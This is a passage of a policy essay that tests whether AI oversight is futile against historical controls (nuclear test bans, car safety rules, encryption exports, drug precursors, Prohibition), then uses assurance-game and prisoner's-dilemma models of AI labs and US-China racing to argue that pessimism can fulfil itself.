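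In February 2026 the United States accused China of using decoupling to hide a smaller test in June 2020, and China denied it. The network had recorded two tiny seismic events 12 seconds apart, but the CTBTO said in a second statement (2026) that they were too weak to identify their cause with confidence. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, could neither confirm nor refute the accusation (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). Inspectors could visit the site only if the treaty were in force. In September the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of decoupled tests (The Straits Times, 2026, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*).

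So Latter's argument still holds, but only for explosions hundreds of times smaller than the one he described. Such tests can help a country check a weapon's safety or improve some designs, but a ban that limits cheats to tests this small is far from futile. Research on detection could also improve the monitoring of AI training, but the training runs that inspectors must look for keep shrinking, whereas a bomb of a given size always releases the same energy.

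### Safer cars and riskier drivers

From 1966 the American government required carmakers to install seat belts, padded dashboards, steering columns that collapse in a crash and other safety devices. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20 percent higher without them. But the economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that "regulation has not decreased highway deaths".

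Peltzman reasoned that drivers trade safety against speed and convenience, so if a crash is less likely to kill them, some will drive faster or less carefully. Expected deaths equal the number of crashes multiplied by the deaths per crash. If deaths per crash would be 20 percent higher without the devices, then 20 percent more equally serious crashes would cancel the gain. He added that many buyers would have chosen some of the devices without a law.

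To test this, he used data from 1947 to 1965 to estimate how the death rate depended on income, alcohol, speed, the share of young drivers and other factors. He then predicted what the rate would have been from 1966 to 1972 without the new rules. The actual rate was no lower than his prediction. Fewer people inside cars died than he predicted, but more pedestrians did, which is what riskier driving would produce. But his comparison between states did not show this pattern.

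The result depends on a prediction of what would have happened without the rules, and small changes to the equations matter a great deal. John Graham and Steven Garber reanalysed the question in 1984 and showed that other reasonable versions of the equations implied the rules had saved many lives.

In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav had a better opportunity to measure an effect, because American states introduced these laws at different times. They could compare changes in states that had just passed a law with changes elsewhere, using data on belt use and deaths from 1983 to 1997. Simply comparing belt use with deaths could mislead, because people may buckle up more often where the roads are dangerous, so Cohen and Einav concentrated on the changes in belt use that the laws had caused.

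They found that a 10 percent rise in belt use reduced deaths among people in cars by about 1.3 percent. Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, which should have risen if drivers had become more reckless, did not increase significantly. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt raised use by about 22 percentage points, twice as much as laws that let them issue a fine only after stopping the driver for something else.

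Cohen and Einav's finding is good evidence against the claim that changes in driving habits always cancel out safety laws, but it does not directly refute Peltzman, who studied rules for carmakers twenty years earlier. Cohen and Einav also found a much smaller benefit than the government had claimed. The critics were therefore right to distrust estimates that ignore how people respond, but wrong to assume, or infer from one fragile calculation, that the response would cancel the whole benefit.

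### Whether governments could regulate the internet

In February 1996 John Perry Barlow, a Grateful Dead lyricist and campaigner for online freedom, published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* in response to an American law against indecent material online. He told governments that they had no moral right to rule the internet and did not possess "any methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear".

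The lawyers David Johnson and David Post made a more careful case that year in *Law and Borders*. They argued that territorial law depends on four things:

1. A government has power over people and property within its borders.
2. The effects of what people do are mostly felt nearby.
3. The people who live under a law have some say in making it.
4. Crossing a border warns people that different rules apply.

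They thought the internet weakened all four, because a web page is equally available everywhere and its author may not know where the readers are. They wrote that attempts to control information as it crossed borders were "likely to prove futile", at least for countries that wanted to take part in world trade. They proposed that cyberspace have its own law, made largely by its users.

Only the first of their four points is about whether governments can enforce a law. The other three are about whether enforcing it is fair, and they would still matter if enforcement were perfect.

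The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith replied in *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998) that a law can work without stopping every violation. Governments have never caught every smuggler, but they can make smuggling expensive enough to discourage most people. They can do the same online by acting against users within their borders, and against companies that have staff, property or customers there. If a foreign website is out of reach, for example, they can act against the local bank that handles its payments.

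A French court tested these ideas in 2000. An anti-racist group and a Jewish student group, both French, sued the American company Yahoo because its auction site let people in France see Nazi memorabilia, which was against French law. Yahoo argued that it could not identify French visitors, and its co-founder Jerry Yang called the request to filter them by nationality "very naive".

The judge, Jean-Jacques Gomez, asked three experts whether this was true. They estimated that Yahoo could recognise about 70 percent of French users from their internet addresses, and nearly 90 percent if it also asked visitors to state their nationality. Gomez gave the company three months to comply before fines of 100,000 francs a day began. Yahoo had a French subsidiary, so it had more to lose in France than an ordinary website did.

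In January 2001 Yahoo banned Nazi items from its auctions. The company denied that the court had caused the decision, and bad publicity may have contributed, but the timing strongly suggests that the order had some influence. French collectors could still find such items on other sites. The ban also went further than the judge had asked, because Americans lost access to auctions that were legal in their own country. Johnson and Post's concern about one country making rules for another was therefore reasonable, even though their forecast about enforcement was poor.

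China is a larger counterexample to that forecast. It filters the foreign internet on a huge scale and still became the world's largest exporter of goods. Many Chinese users know how to get around the filters, but most do not bother. The filtering's effectiveness does not make it good, and few people who reject the futility argument would want their own government to copy it.

Goldsmith's reply works best when a law can act on a company that has something to lose. It works less well when people can copy and use a forbidden product without any company's help. American officials discovered this in the same decade with their export controls on encryption software, and open-weight models pose the same difficulty.

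## Controls that were rightly called futile

Until 1996 the United States regulated exports of strong encryption like exports of weapons. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. American spies and police wanted to keep reading the messages of foreign governments and criminals. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, the controls covered products with keys longer than 40 bits.

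Each extra bit of key length doubles the number of possible keys. A computer that tries a billion keys a second would try every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes and every 56-bit key in a little over two years. Trying every 128-bit key would take it about 10^22 years.

In late 1996 the Clinton administration moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department. Companies could then export 56-bit products if they filed a plan to develop versions with "recovery" features, which would let the authorities obtain the key.

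Critics replied that foreigners could already buy strong encryption elsewhere, so the controls only cost American companies sales. Wolfe (1998) added in *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products* that researchers abroad would find it easier to build on strong American algorithms as the patents expired.

Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, tried to count the foreign alternatives to American encryption products. They posted requests on mailing lists, read trade magazines and searched the web. They found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than an earlier survey found in December 1997. At least 167 used algorithms stronger than the 56-bit American standard. Their laboratory had also bought some foreign products over the years and judged them comparable in quality to American ones on average.

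The survey had some weaknesses. A group called Americans for Computer Privacy paid for part of it, and two of the researchers worked for an American security company with an interest in exporting. The researchers counted products, not sales, and some of the increase may reflect better searching. Only 167 of the products, about a fifth, definitely had strong encryption. But a foreign bank needs only one good product, so 167 were enough to support the critics' argument.

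### What the encryption controls achieved

The controls still affected people who did not seek out encryption. Hoffman and colleagues quote a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, which found that American software still dominated world markets and that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of their general-purpose software. The agencies had an interest in defending the policy, but browsers illustrate what they described. German banks could not get strong encryption in the Netscape or Microsoft browsers, so a customer who used the standard version had weak protection.

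The banks found a way around this. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, offered them stronger encryption and within about four years had half of the European market for internet banking software. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a program that rerouted a weak browser's traffic through its own 128-bit encryption.

The controls were futile as a way to keep strong encryption from a determined buyer, but they probably slowed its spread among ordinary users for several years. That delay helped intelligence agencies less than it might seem, because a foreign ministry or a smuggling ring has more reason than most people to buy stronger encryption.

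The administration announced much looser rules in September 1999 and put them into force the following January, but some controls remained. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), officials still had to review products before sale, and companies had to report exports afterwards. The government also kept its power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, military organisations and "nations of concern".

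### A legal test for futility

American export law has a procedure, called the foreign availability test, for deciding whether a control is futile. It applies only to controls imposed for national security reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that now runs export controls, sets out the rules in its *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*.

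Any company or other interested party can ask the bureau to assess a control at any time. An exporter whose licence application has failed has 90 days to ask for approval of that particular sale. Committees of technical experts that advise the government can also start an assessment, and so can the Secretary of Commerce. The evidence must show four things:

- **Availability in fact.** The country that the control is aimed at makes the product itself or can get it from a third country.
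- **A non-US source.** The supplier is outside American jurisdiction.
- **Sufficient quantity.** There is enough of the product to make the control ineffective. For China and other countries on a list of "controlled countries", this means enough to meet the country's military needs, so that American exports would add little to its military potential.
- **Comparable quality.** The foreign product is similar in function, technical approach, performance, service life and anything else that matters to the purpose of the control.

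Catalogues, sales receipts, photographs and eyewitness reports count as evidence. When a company requests an assessment, the Secretary should decide within four months of its start. If the product passes the test, the government removes the licence requirement or approves the sale, unless it has foreign policy reasons to refuse or the President overrides the finding. An override lasts six months, or up to 18 if the President extends it, during which the government must try to persuade the supplying countries to stop. If they refuse, the control ends. So when the replacement rate is close to 1, officials can give up the control or try to lower the rate.

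The test has succeeded at least a few times, though the published record is patchy. By July 1987 the Commerce Department had begun 35 assessments and completed nine, two of which led it to lift a control. GAO's *Export Controls* (1988), a report by Congress's auditors, found that cases took an average of 16 months, not the 90 days Congress had envisaged. Commerce was also reluctant to publish a decision without the Defense Department's agreement. In one case GAO described to Congress in 1987, officials had preliminarily found that communist countries could get automatic silicon-wafer saws elsewhere, but the controls on selling the saws to those countries were still in force 29 months after the study began.

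A later successful claim concerned machines that etch circuits into silicon chips. In July 2014 an industry association claimed that China could buy comparable machines from a Chinese manufacturer. American officials visited the manufacturer and a factory that used one of its machines, and in February 2015 the government announced in the Federal Register (2015) that the claim was correct. Three months later, a rule in the Federal Register (2015) made the machines eligible for an exception to the licensing requirement.

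Companies rarely use the procedure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* estimated that two applicants would each spend 255 hours on the paperwork, and the Department of Commerce (2016) mentioned "the small number of claims received". A company has little reason to spend that much effort on a control that barely reduces its sales, even if the control achieves nothing. The two successes out of nine in the 1980s therefore cannot show what share of all export controls are futile.

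The test did not settle the dispute over encryption either. When President Clinton moved encryption to the Commerce Department in 1996, he exempted it from mandatory foreign availability reviews. In 1999 a bill's sponsor told a U.S. Senate hearing that the bill would allow exports of strong encryption whenever foreign products were equally strong. A Senate committee approved the bill, but Congress took no further action, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

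### Britain's bans on machines and emigrants

Britain tried to keep industrial technology at home for more than a century. A law of 1719 forbade craftsmen to emigrate to rival countries, and later laws banned exports of tools and machines, especially those for making textiles. In *On the Exportation of Machinery*, a chapter of his 1832 book on manufacturing, Babbage explains that supporters of the bans feared foreigners would use British machines to compete with British manufacturers. He objected that the bans sacrificed the people who made machines to the people who used them.

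People carried much of the knowledge abroad in their heads. *On Early Technology Transfer*, a history from the European industrial heritage network ERIH, describes John Holker, an English Catholic born near Manchester who worked for the French government for several decades. He collected samples of English tools and products and persuaded experienced workers to bring their skills to France.

Smugglers also took machinery out of Britain. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a set of blog notes on the historian David Jeremy's research, reports that they loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance for the trade. Britain's customs service was too weak to stop them. In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) found that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite the officials' ingenuity. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in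 1824 and the ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

The bans may have delayed other countries by some years, but it is hard to say how many. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English cotton mill, emigrated in 1789 and had copies of Richard Arkwright's spinning machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. Arkwright had patented his machine in 1769, so the gap was about 21 years, but the bans did not cause all of it. In *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, a study of the Philadelphia region, Jeremy concluded that the timing also depended on markets and technical limits. An American with a smuggled machine still needed workers who could run it and customers for the yarn.

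### Methamphetamine ingredients

In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of the chemicals that illegal laboratories used to make methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, and admissions for treatment fell by 35 percent.

The price returned to its original level within four months. Purity and both kinds of admission were close to their earlier levels within eighteen months. There was no sign of a substantial fall in violent or property crime at any point.

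The evidence on price is mixed. In *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, Reuter and Caulkins (2003) found no rise in 1995 in a government price series. But they also reported that the share of men arrested in San Diego who tested positive for methamphetamine fell from 41 percent in 1994 to 29 percent in 1996, which supports the finding that people used less of it for a while.

Reuter and Caulkins also point out that the benefit depends more on the total effect over time than on the peak effect. If hospital admissions fell by half at once and then recovered at a steady rate over eighteen months, the control would have prevented as many admissions as normally occur in four and a half months. That is a real benefit, though it may not have been worth the cost.

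Later controls were less effective. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 American states limited sales of cold medicines that contain the same ingredients. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, used the laws' different starting dates to estimate their effect and found that the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state fell by 36 percent. They found no evidence that people used less of the drug or paid more for it. Imports from Mexico had increased at about the same time and probably replaced the lost production.

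The producers had already adapted several times. A 1988 law regulated the ingredients in bulk powder but not in tablets, and later laws covered tablets but exempted some packaging. Each time, producers switched to whatever remained unregulated. The Congressional Research Service's *Methamphetamine* describes how traffickers also exploited Canada's lack of controls until 2003 and then moved production to Mexico.

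The state laws still had some use. Home laboratories can explode, and they leave toxic waste for neighbours and children. A law that moves production from kitchens to foreign factories is quite effective at preventing kitchen fires, even though it is futile as a way to reduce drug use.

### Drinking under Prohibition

The United States banned the manufacture and sale of alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Because there were no reliable sales figures for illegal alcohol, Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated drinking from statistics on deaths, mental health and crime. They found that drinking first fell to about 30 percent of its earlier level, then rose to 60 or 70 percent over the next several years. If the ban caused the whole change, the replacement rate was about 0.3 at the start and rose to 0.6 or 0.7 as smugglers and illegal distillers became established.

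The ban may not have caused the whole change, though. Drinking was almost the same just after Prohibition as in its last years. If the law had still been preventing a third of all drinking, one would expect a jump when it ended. The ban may have almost stopped working by then. Or drinking may not have jumped because Americans had less money during the Depression and legal brewers and bars needed time to reopen.

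Miron's later work points to a smaller effect. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concluded that the effect was modest and that Prohibition may even have increased drinking. One reason may be that illegal sellers could avoid taxes and regulations cheaply, so prices did not rise much. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) compared death rates across states and estimated that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis, a liver disease often caused by heavy drinking, by about 10 to 20 percent. Prohibition was therefore not a complete failure, but it did not come close to ending the trade in alcohol.

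### Why these controls leaked

In most of these cases, many people could supply the forbidden product, copying it was cheap, customers wanted it badly, and suppliers needed little equipment that officials could see. Encryption had all four features to an extreme degree. Hoffman and colleagues identified 512 foreign companies that made or distributed it. Another copy of an encryption program cost almost nothing, banks needed encryption to do business online, and the software could run on an ordinary computer.

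The other cases fit less well. A cotton mill is large and easy to find, but British officials had no power over one in Rhode Island. Methamphetamine laboratories are easy to hide, but only large factories carry out the complicated industrial process that produces their main ingredients. That made it possible to cut the supply so sharply in 1995.

The features matter mostly because they determine how quickly a new supplier can replace an old one. The Clinton administration barely delayed determined buyers of encryption because foreign products were already on sale. The methamphetamine trade took from a few months to a year and a half to recover. A country copying British spinning machines had to train workers and build mills, which could take years even after a smuggler delivered the first machine.

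A list of features drawn from failed controls could also describe successful ones. The control of CFCs is a useful check because it succeeded. A few large chemical companies made most CFCs, and a competitor needed a chemical plant. Even the secret factories in China could not replace most of the production that the Montreal Protocol had eliminated.

AI oversight has several possible targets, and they differ a great deal on these features.

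| Feature | Training a frontier model | An open-weight model after release | Using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many suppliers | No, only a few companies can afford it | Yes, anyone with a copy can pass it on | Yes, through rival services and downloaded models |
| Cheap copying | Partly, since methods and outputs spread but chips do not | Yes | Yes, a user can switch to another service in minutes |
| Strong demand | Yes | Yes | Yes |
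| Little visible equipment | No, it takes large data centres | Often, though the largest models need expensive servers | Yes, a phone is enough |

Demand is strong for encryption, CFCs and frontier training, so it can't explain any difference between them. Frontier training only partly shares one of the other features that made controls futile. A developer whose government stops it from training can't download a replacement for 100,000 advanced chips, and building new chip factories takes years. Controls on frontier training are therefore more like controls on CFCs than controls on encryption. They could still fail, because distillation and better training methods reduce the number of chips a rival needs.

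The 2015 decision on etching machines shows how such a bottleneck can weaken. Once China could make its own etching machines, an American control on them achieved little. But a chip factory needs many kinds of machine, and it can't make up for a missing one by buying more of another. The most advanced chips also require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which for years only the Dutch company ASML could supply. So a control on one part of the supply chain can be futile while a control on another part still works.

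A published open-weight model resembles encryption software in the 1990s. The Clinton administration's experience suggests that export controls could reduce casual use, especially if large companies stopped building the model into their products. The controls would do very little to stop a criminal from getting a copy.

Before a model is published, a government can still require safety tests and a developer can remove dangerous skills, as Moonshot did. Whether this achieves anything depends on what other developers have already published. The foreign availability test is a useful standard for judging this because it compares products on the qualities that matter to the control's purpose. For example, if an open-weight model were as good as a withheld one at building websites but much worse at breaking into networks, its availability would not make withholding the other model futile.

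Controls on using AI vary most in how enforceable they are, because enforcement depends on who the user is. A government that forbids students to use a chatbot at home faces all the problems of Prohibition, with the added difficulty that students don't need a smuggler to get access. Hospitals, banks and large employers are easier to regulate, because officials know where they are and can often fine them or withdraw a licence. But officials may still be unable to tell from outside whether these organizations are using AI, as New York's officials found with hiring software, so a regulator would need the power to inspect records.

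## How belief in futility can make itself true

Whether rival companies or countries will slow down depends partly on what each expects the others to do. If they are pessimistic enough about each other, they can end up in a race because they expected one. By contrast, a criminal can copy a published open-weight model whatever anyone believes about oversight.

### The idle argument

Ancient philosophers had an argument for doing nothing, which they called the idle argument. Cicero discussed it in *On Fate*, and the Logic Museum website reproduces the passage with an English translation. It concerns someone who is ill:

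1. If fate has decided that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If fate has decided that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. Fate has decided one or the other.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero reports a reply by Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher of the third century BC who believed in fate himself. Chrysippus accepted that some events will happen whatever anyone does, and gave the day of Socrates' death as an example. But he argued that other events are fated together. If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, it makes no sense to add that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent, because he must also be fated to have one. In the same way, the patient may be fated both to call a doctor and to recover.

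So the first two premises are false for any illness that needs a doctor's help. People make the same mistake when they reason that regulation can't save us if AI is going to destroy us, and that we don't need it if AI is going to be safe. Cicero remarked that this reasoning would abolish all action, so an accelerationist who used it against safety laws would also have to stop building data centres.

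Cicero also noticed that the argument can be restated without fate, using only true predictions, so Chrysippus's reply is useful for thinking about forecasts. If a forecaster correctly predicts that there will be no AI catastrophe before 2040, the prediction may be correct only because governments will act in time. Similarly, someone may think a catastrophe is 90 percent likely because he expects governments to do very little, but his estimate is no reason for them to do even less.

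### Merton's bank run

The idle argument is a mistake in logic, but believing it can have consequences. A patient who believes it may refuse to call a doctor and die, and his friends may then conclude that he was right about his chances.

Merton (1948) named this kind of process in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. He defined it as a false belief about a situation that leads people to behave in a new way, which then makes the belief true. His main example is an invented bank in 1932, which is sound until a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. They queue up to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. Merton called the result a "reign of error", because whoever started the rumour can point to the failure as proof that it was true.

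He thought war could begin the same way. If two countries believe war between them is inevitable, each will treat the other's defensive preparations as a threat and respond with more of its own. The stockpiles grow until the expectation of war helps cause one.

Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at first. If the bank had already lost its depositors' money, the rumour would have been correct from the start. Calling a prediction self-fulfilling therefore requires knowing what would have happened if people had not believed it, and the outcome alone cannot show this.

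One of Merton's real cases suggests how to test whether a belief has made itself true. Many white American trade unionists refused to admit Black workers on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Merton argued that exclusion had caused the strikebreaking, because thousands of Black workers were unemployed after the First World War and could not afford to refuse an employer's offer. He pointed out that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries where unions later admitted Black workers. A similar test for AI would need a period in which developers had good reason to expect restraint from one another, and there has not yet been one.

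In a footnote, Merton mentions the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy" that changes people's behaviour in ways that keep it from coming true. Kennedy's warning about 15 or 20 nuclear powers may have been one. A frightening forecast can therefore make itself true or false, and which happens may depend largely on whether the people who hear it think they can do anything about it.

### A choice between pacing and racing

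A simple game shows when pessimism causes a race and when it only predicts one. Suppose two developers must each choose to pace or race without knowing the other's choice. The invented figures below show how good each outcome is for the developer making the choice.

| | The other paces | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **You pace** | 4 | 0 |
| **You race** | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the chance that the other developer paces. Pacing is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pacing is therefore better when

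4p > 2 + p, which means p > 2/3.

If each developer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the other will pace, pacing looks worth 2.4 and racing looks worth 2.6. Both therefore race and get 2, although both could have had 4 by pacing. Each then sees the other racing and concludes that it was right to distrust the other. This is an assurance game, and the pessimism is self-fulfilling in Merton's sense, because two developers with enough confidence in each other would have paced.

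The same calculation works for other figures. Let x be what a developer loses by pacing instead of racing when the other races, and y what it gains by pacing instead of racing when the other paces. The confidence it needs before pacing is

x / (x + y).

In the table x is 2 and y is 1, which gives two thirds.

Suppose the payoff for racing against a pacer is 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the lone racer captures the whole market. Racing then yields 1 point more than pacing if the other developer paces and 2 points more if it races, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Pessimism is correct here whatever people believe, because a developer would race even if it trusted its rival completely.

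That is true of a single decision, but companies make such decisions repeatedly. Suppose each developer promises to pace until the other races, and then to race forever. If w is the chance of another round, pacing throughout is worth 4 / (1 − w), while racing now is worth 5 + 2w / (1 − w). Pacing is at least as good when w is one third or more. Belief matters again here, because the promise works only if the other side expects the developer to keep it. But a company that thinks one breakthrough will end the competition does not expect many more rounds.

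Verification can help by reducing how much a developer loses when it trusts the wrong rival. A developer that discovers early that the other is racing can resume before it falls far behind. If this raises the lone pacer's payoff in the original game from 0 to 1.5, x falls to 0.5 and the confidence needed to pace falls to one third. Two developers who each put the chance of the other's restraint at 60 percent will now both pace, even though their estimates haven't changed.

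Deposit insurance stops bank runs in much the same way. The US government has insured ordinary deposits since 1934, so a depositor who hears a rumour has little to lose by leaving her money in the bank. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed after a run in 2023, held mostly deposits above the insured limit.

Early warning would not be enough in the prisoner's dilemma. Even with a payoff of 1.5 for pacing alone, a developer would still do better by racing, whatever the other did. Governments would also have to penalize a developer that raced while the other paced, and the penalty would have to exceed 1 point to bring that developer's payoff below 4.

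Having more rivals makes trust harder. Suppose a developer benefits from pacing only if all its rivals pace too, and it thinks each is 90 percent likely to do so, independently of the others. With three rivals, the chance that all of them pace is 73 percent, which is above the two thirds required in the original game. With four, it is 66 percent, just below that threshold.

### What the companies' support for pacing reveals

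On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signers included senior executives. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask for a slowdown. They involved the government because, they said, each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down.

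The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces the letter's text and a count of signatures by employer. On the first day, 546 people at Anthropic had signed, about 10 percent of its staff, compared with 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. The organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, so the low shares do not mean that the rest were opposed. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Willison (2026) gave a later total of 1,324 signatures.

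Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) said that everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down together, but that any company slowing down alone risks defeat. That description fits an assurance game as well as it fits a prisoner's dilemma. In both games, slowing down alone is the worst outcome for a company, and slowing down together is better than racing together. The games differ only in what a company would do if it were sure its rivals would slow down.

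The letter does not settle that question either. Players in a prisoner's dilemma would also sign a binding agreement to pace, since it would give them 4 each instead of 2, but they would then look for ways to break it. Support for developing the tools is therefore good evidence that many employees dislike the race, but weak evidence about how their companies would behave if their rivals slowed down.

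Statements by chief executives have the same limitation. In September, after Amodei changed his mind about slowing down, Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed with him. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement between competitors. But ChinaTechNews' *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026) pointed out that every one of them was "still building what it says it fears".

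A company in an assurance game would keep building if it doubted that the others would stop, so continuing to build doesn't prove hypocrisy or a prisoner's dilemma. The White House science adviser told the companies that they were free to stop if they believed their products were dangerous. That would be a good answer if each company worried only about its own products, but it doesn't help a company that fears what its competitors will build while it waits.

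The companies may have different incentives. A developer who thinks an uncontrolled AI could kill everyone has little to gain by racing against rivals who pace, but one who considers that risk negligible might gain a lot. Axios reports that about 40 percent of the stock market depends on enthusiasm for AI, which suggests how much money is at stake. If one of two developers is in a prisoner's dilemma, it will race whatever the other does, and the other will race in response even if it would have preferred to pace. A single determined competitor can therefore justify everyone else's pessimism. Mowshowitz noticed that employees of Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, were conspicuously missing from the letter.

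More convincing evidence would come from a company that had a clear chance to overtake paused rivals and did not take it. Companies could run smaller tests by each postponing one training run for a few weeks and letting outsiders verify the delay. If all of them kept their word, the next postponement would require less trust. OpenAI's Geoff Penington, who signed the letter, expects difficulties with antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. So companies may need government permission even for a small experiment.

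The letter changed some people's expectations. Mowshowitz wrote that it made him noticeably more hopeful, partly because he thought it likely to have influence and partly because he had not known that such a letter could attract so much support. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, also became more optimistic, largely because of the letter. Both follow AI safety closely, but their reactions illustrate how a public statement can weaken pessimism even when it binds nobody. For example, a worried engineer at OpenAI can now see that hundreds of people at Anthropic and Google share her worries.

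Another commentator Mowshowitz quotes used to think that slowing down was pointless, "like slightly delaying a roller coaster". He changed his mind for one of Amodei's reasons, that extra time had become more useful. He had seen how much AI agents sped up the best safety researchers, and decided that six more months might determine the outcome.

### Whether the United States and China are in an assurance game

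Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), argue that a race between countries to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma (also called an assurance game), not a prisoner's dilemma. They start from the usual reason for racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival that expected to lose might attack first or steal the technology. The winner might lose control of a system stronger than any army, and even if it kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own democracy. Winning would therefore be worth much less than it seems.

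They illustrate this with a table of payoffs. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 2. In the formula above, x is then 1 and y is 8, so a country should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that the other will too, which is a level of trust almost any government could reach.

But another of their examples requires far more trust. They imagine that the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If Chinese superintelligence would be as bad for the United States as losing control, the United States should hold back only if it is more than 90 percent confident that China will too, so it will go ahead. Both examples are assurance games, but restraint is easy in the first and nearly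 impossible in the second. Showing that states are in an assurance game is therefore not enough on its own to justify optimism.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, do not assume which game states are in. In their model, two countries each choose to race or to pause development of superintelligence. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe for everyone, a figure they base loosely on surveys of AI researchers. What happens then depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains, how certain people are that superintelligence is possible, and how bad a catastrophe would be. They find four possible situations:

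- Both countries pause, because each considers racing too dangerous whatever the other does.
- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
- Both would pause if they trusted each other, and race if they did not.
- The leader pauses, but the country behind races to overtake it.

A simplified version shows why the size of the catastrophe matters so much. Suppose the two countries are equally capable, a safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C. If both pause, each later has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racer is sure to get there first but has a 15% chance of catastrophe, so racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. Pausing with the other country is better than racing only when C is above about 2.3.

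The two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma below that figure and an assurance game above it, where the trust they need falls as C rises. If a catastrophe is five times as bad as victory is good, each needs to be about 52 percent confident that the other will pause. If it is ten times as bad, 27 percent is enough. Two governments that agree about the 15 percent may therefore still be in different games if one thinks of superintelligence mainly as a weapon and the other thinks of it mainly as a threat to everyone.

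Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of losing control is growing. They cite open letters from researchers, and polls in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. These are evidence of public and expert opinion, but they are weaker evidence of the views of the presidents and generals who would decide, and no evidence of what Chinese leaders think.

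Analysts also disagree about how much the winner would gain. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian international politics institute oiip, describes the competition between America and China as "genuinely first-past-the-post". In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) replies to people who point out that the companies are obviously racing. She compares the companies to chess champions who are playing aggressively although there may be no tournament. Their behaviour shows that they believe there is something to win, but they could be wrong. Her argument does not establish that the prize is worthless, but it is a useful warning against inferring the payoffs from the racing.

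### Talk of a race

Calling AI development a race may change how developers behave. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race. They worried that developers who believe they are in a race will cut corners on safety and governance, and that the risk of conflict will grow. They also suggested that researchers could describe AI development in ways that encourage cooperation.

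In terms of the game, race rhetoric can do harm by lowering each side's estimate of the chance that the other will pace, and by making victory seem more valuable. The second effect is worse, because it could persuade people that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which no reassurance would help. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, racing becomes more attractive to countries when they are more certain that superintelligence is possible, so a confident prediction of superintelligence could also encourage a race.

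Some of the rhetoric serves commercial interests. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting competition with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. Andreessen, for example, wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI was that China "wins global dominance". The article draws on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it is not independent support for his earlier warning.

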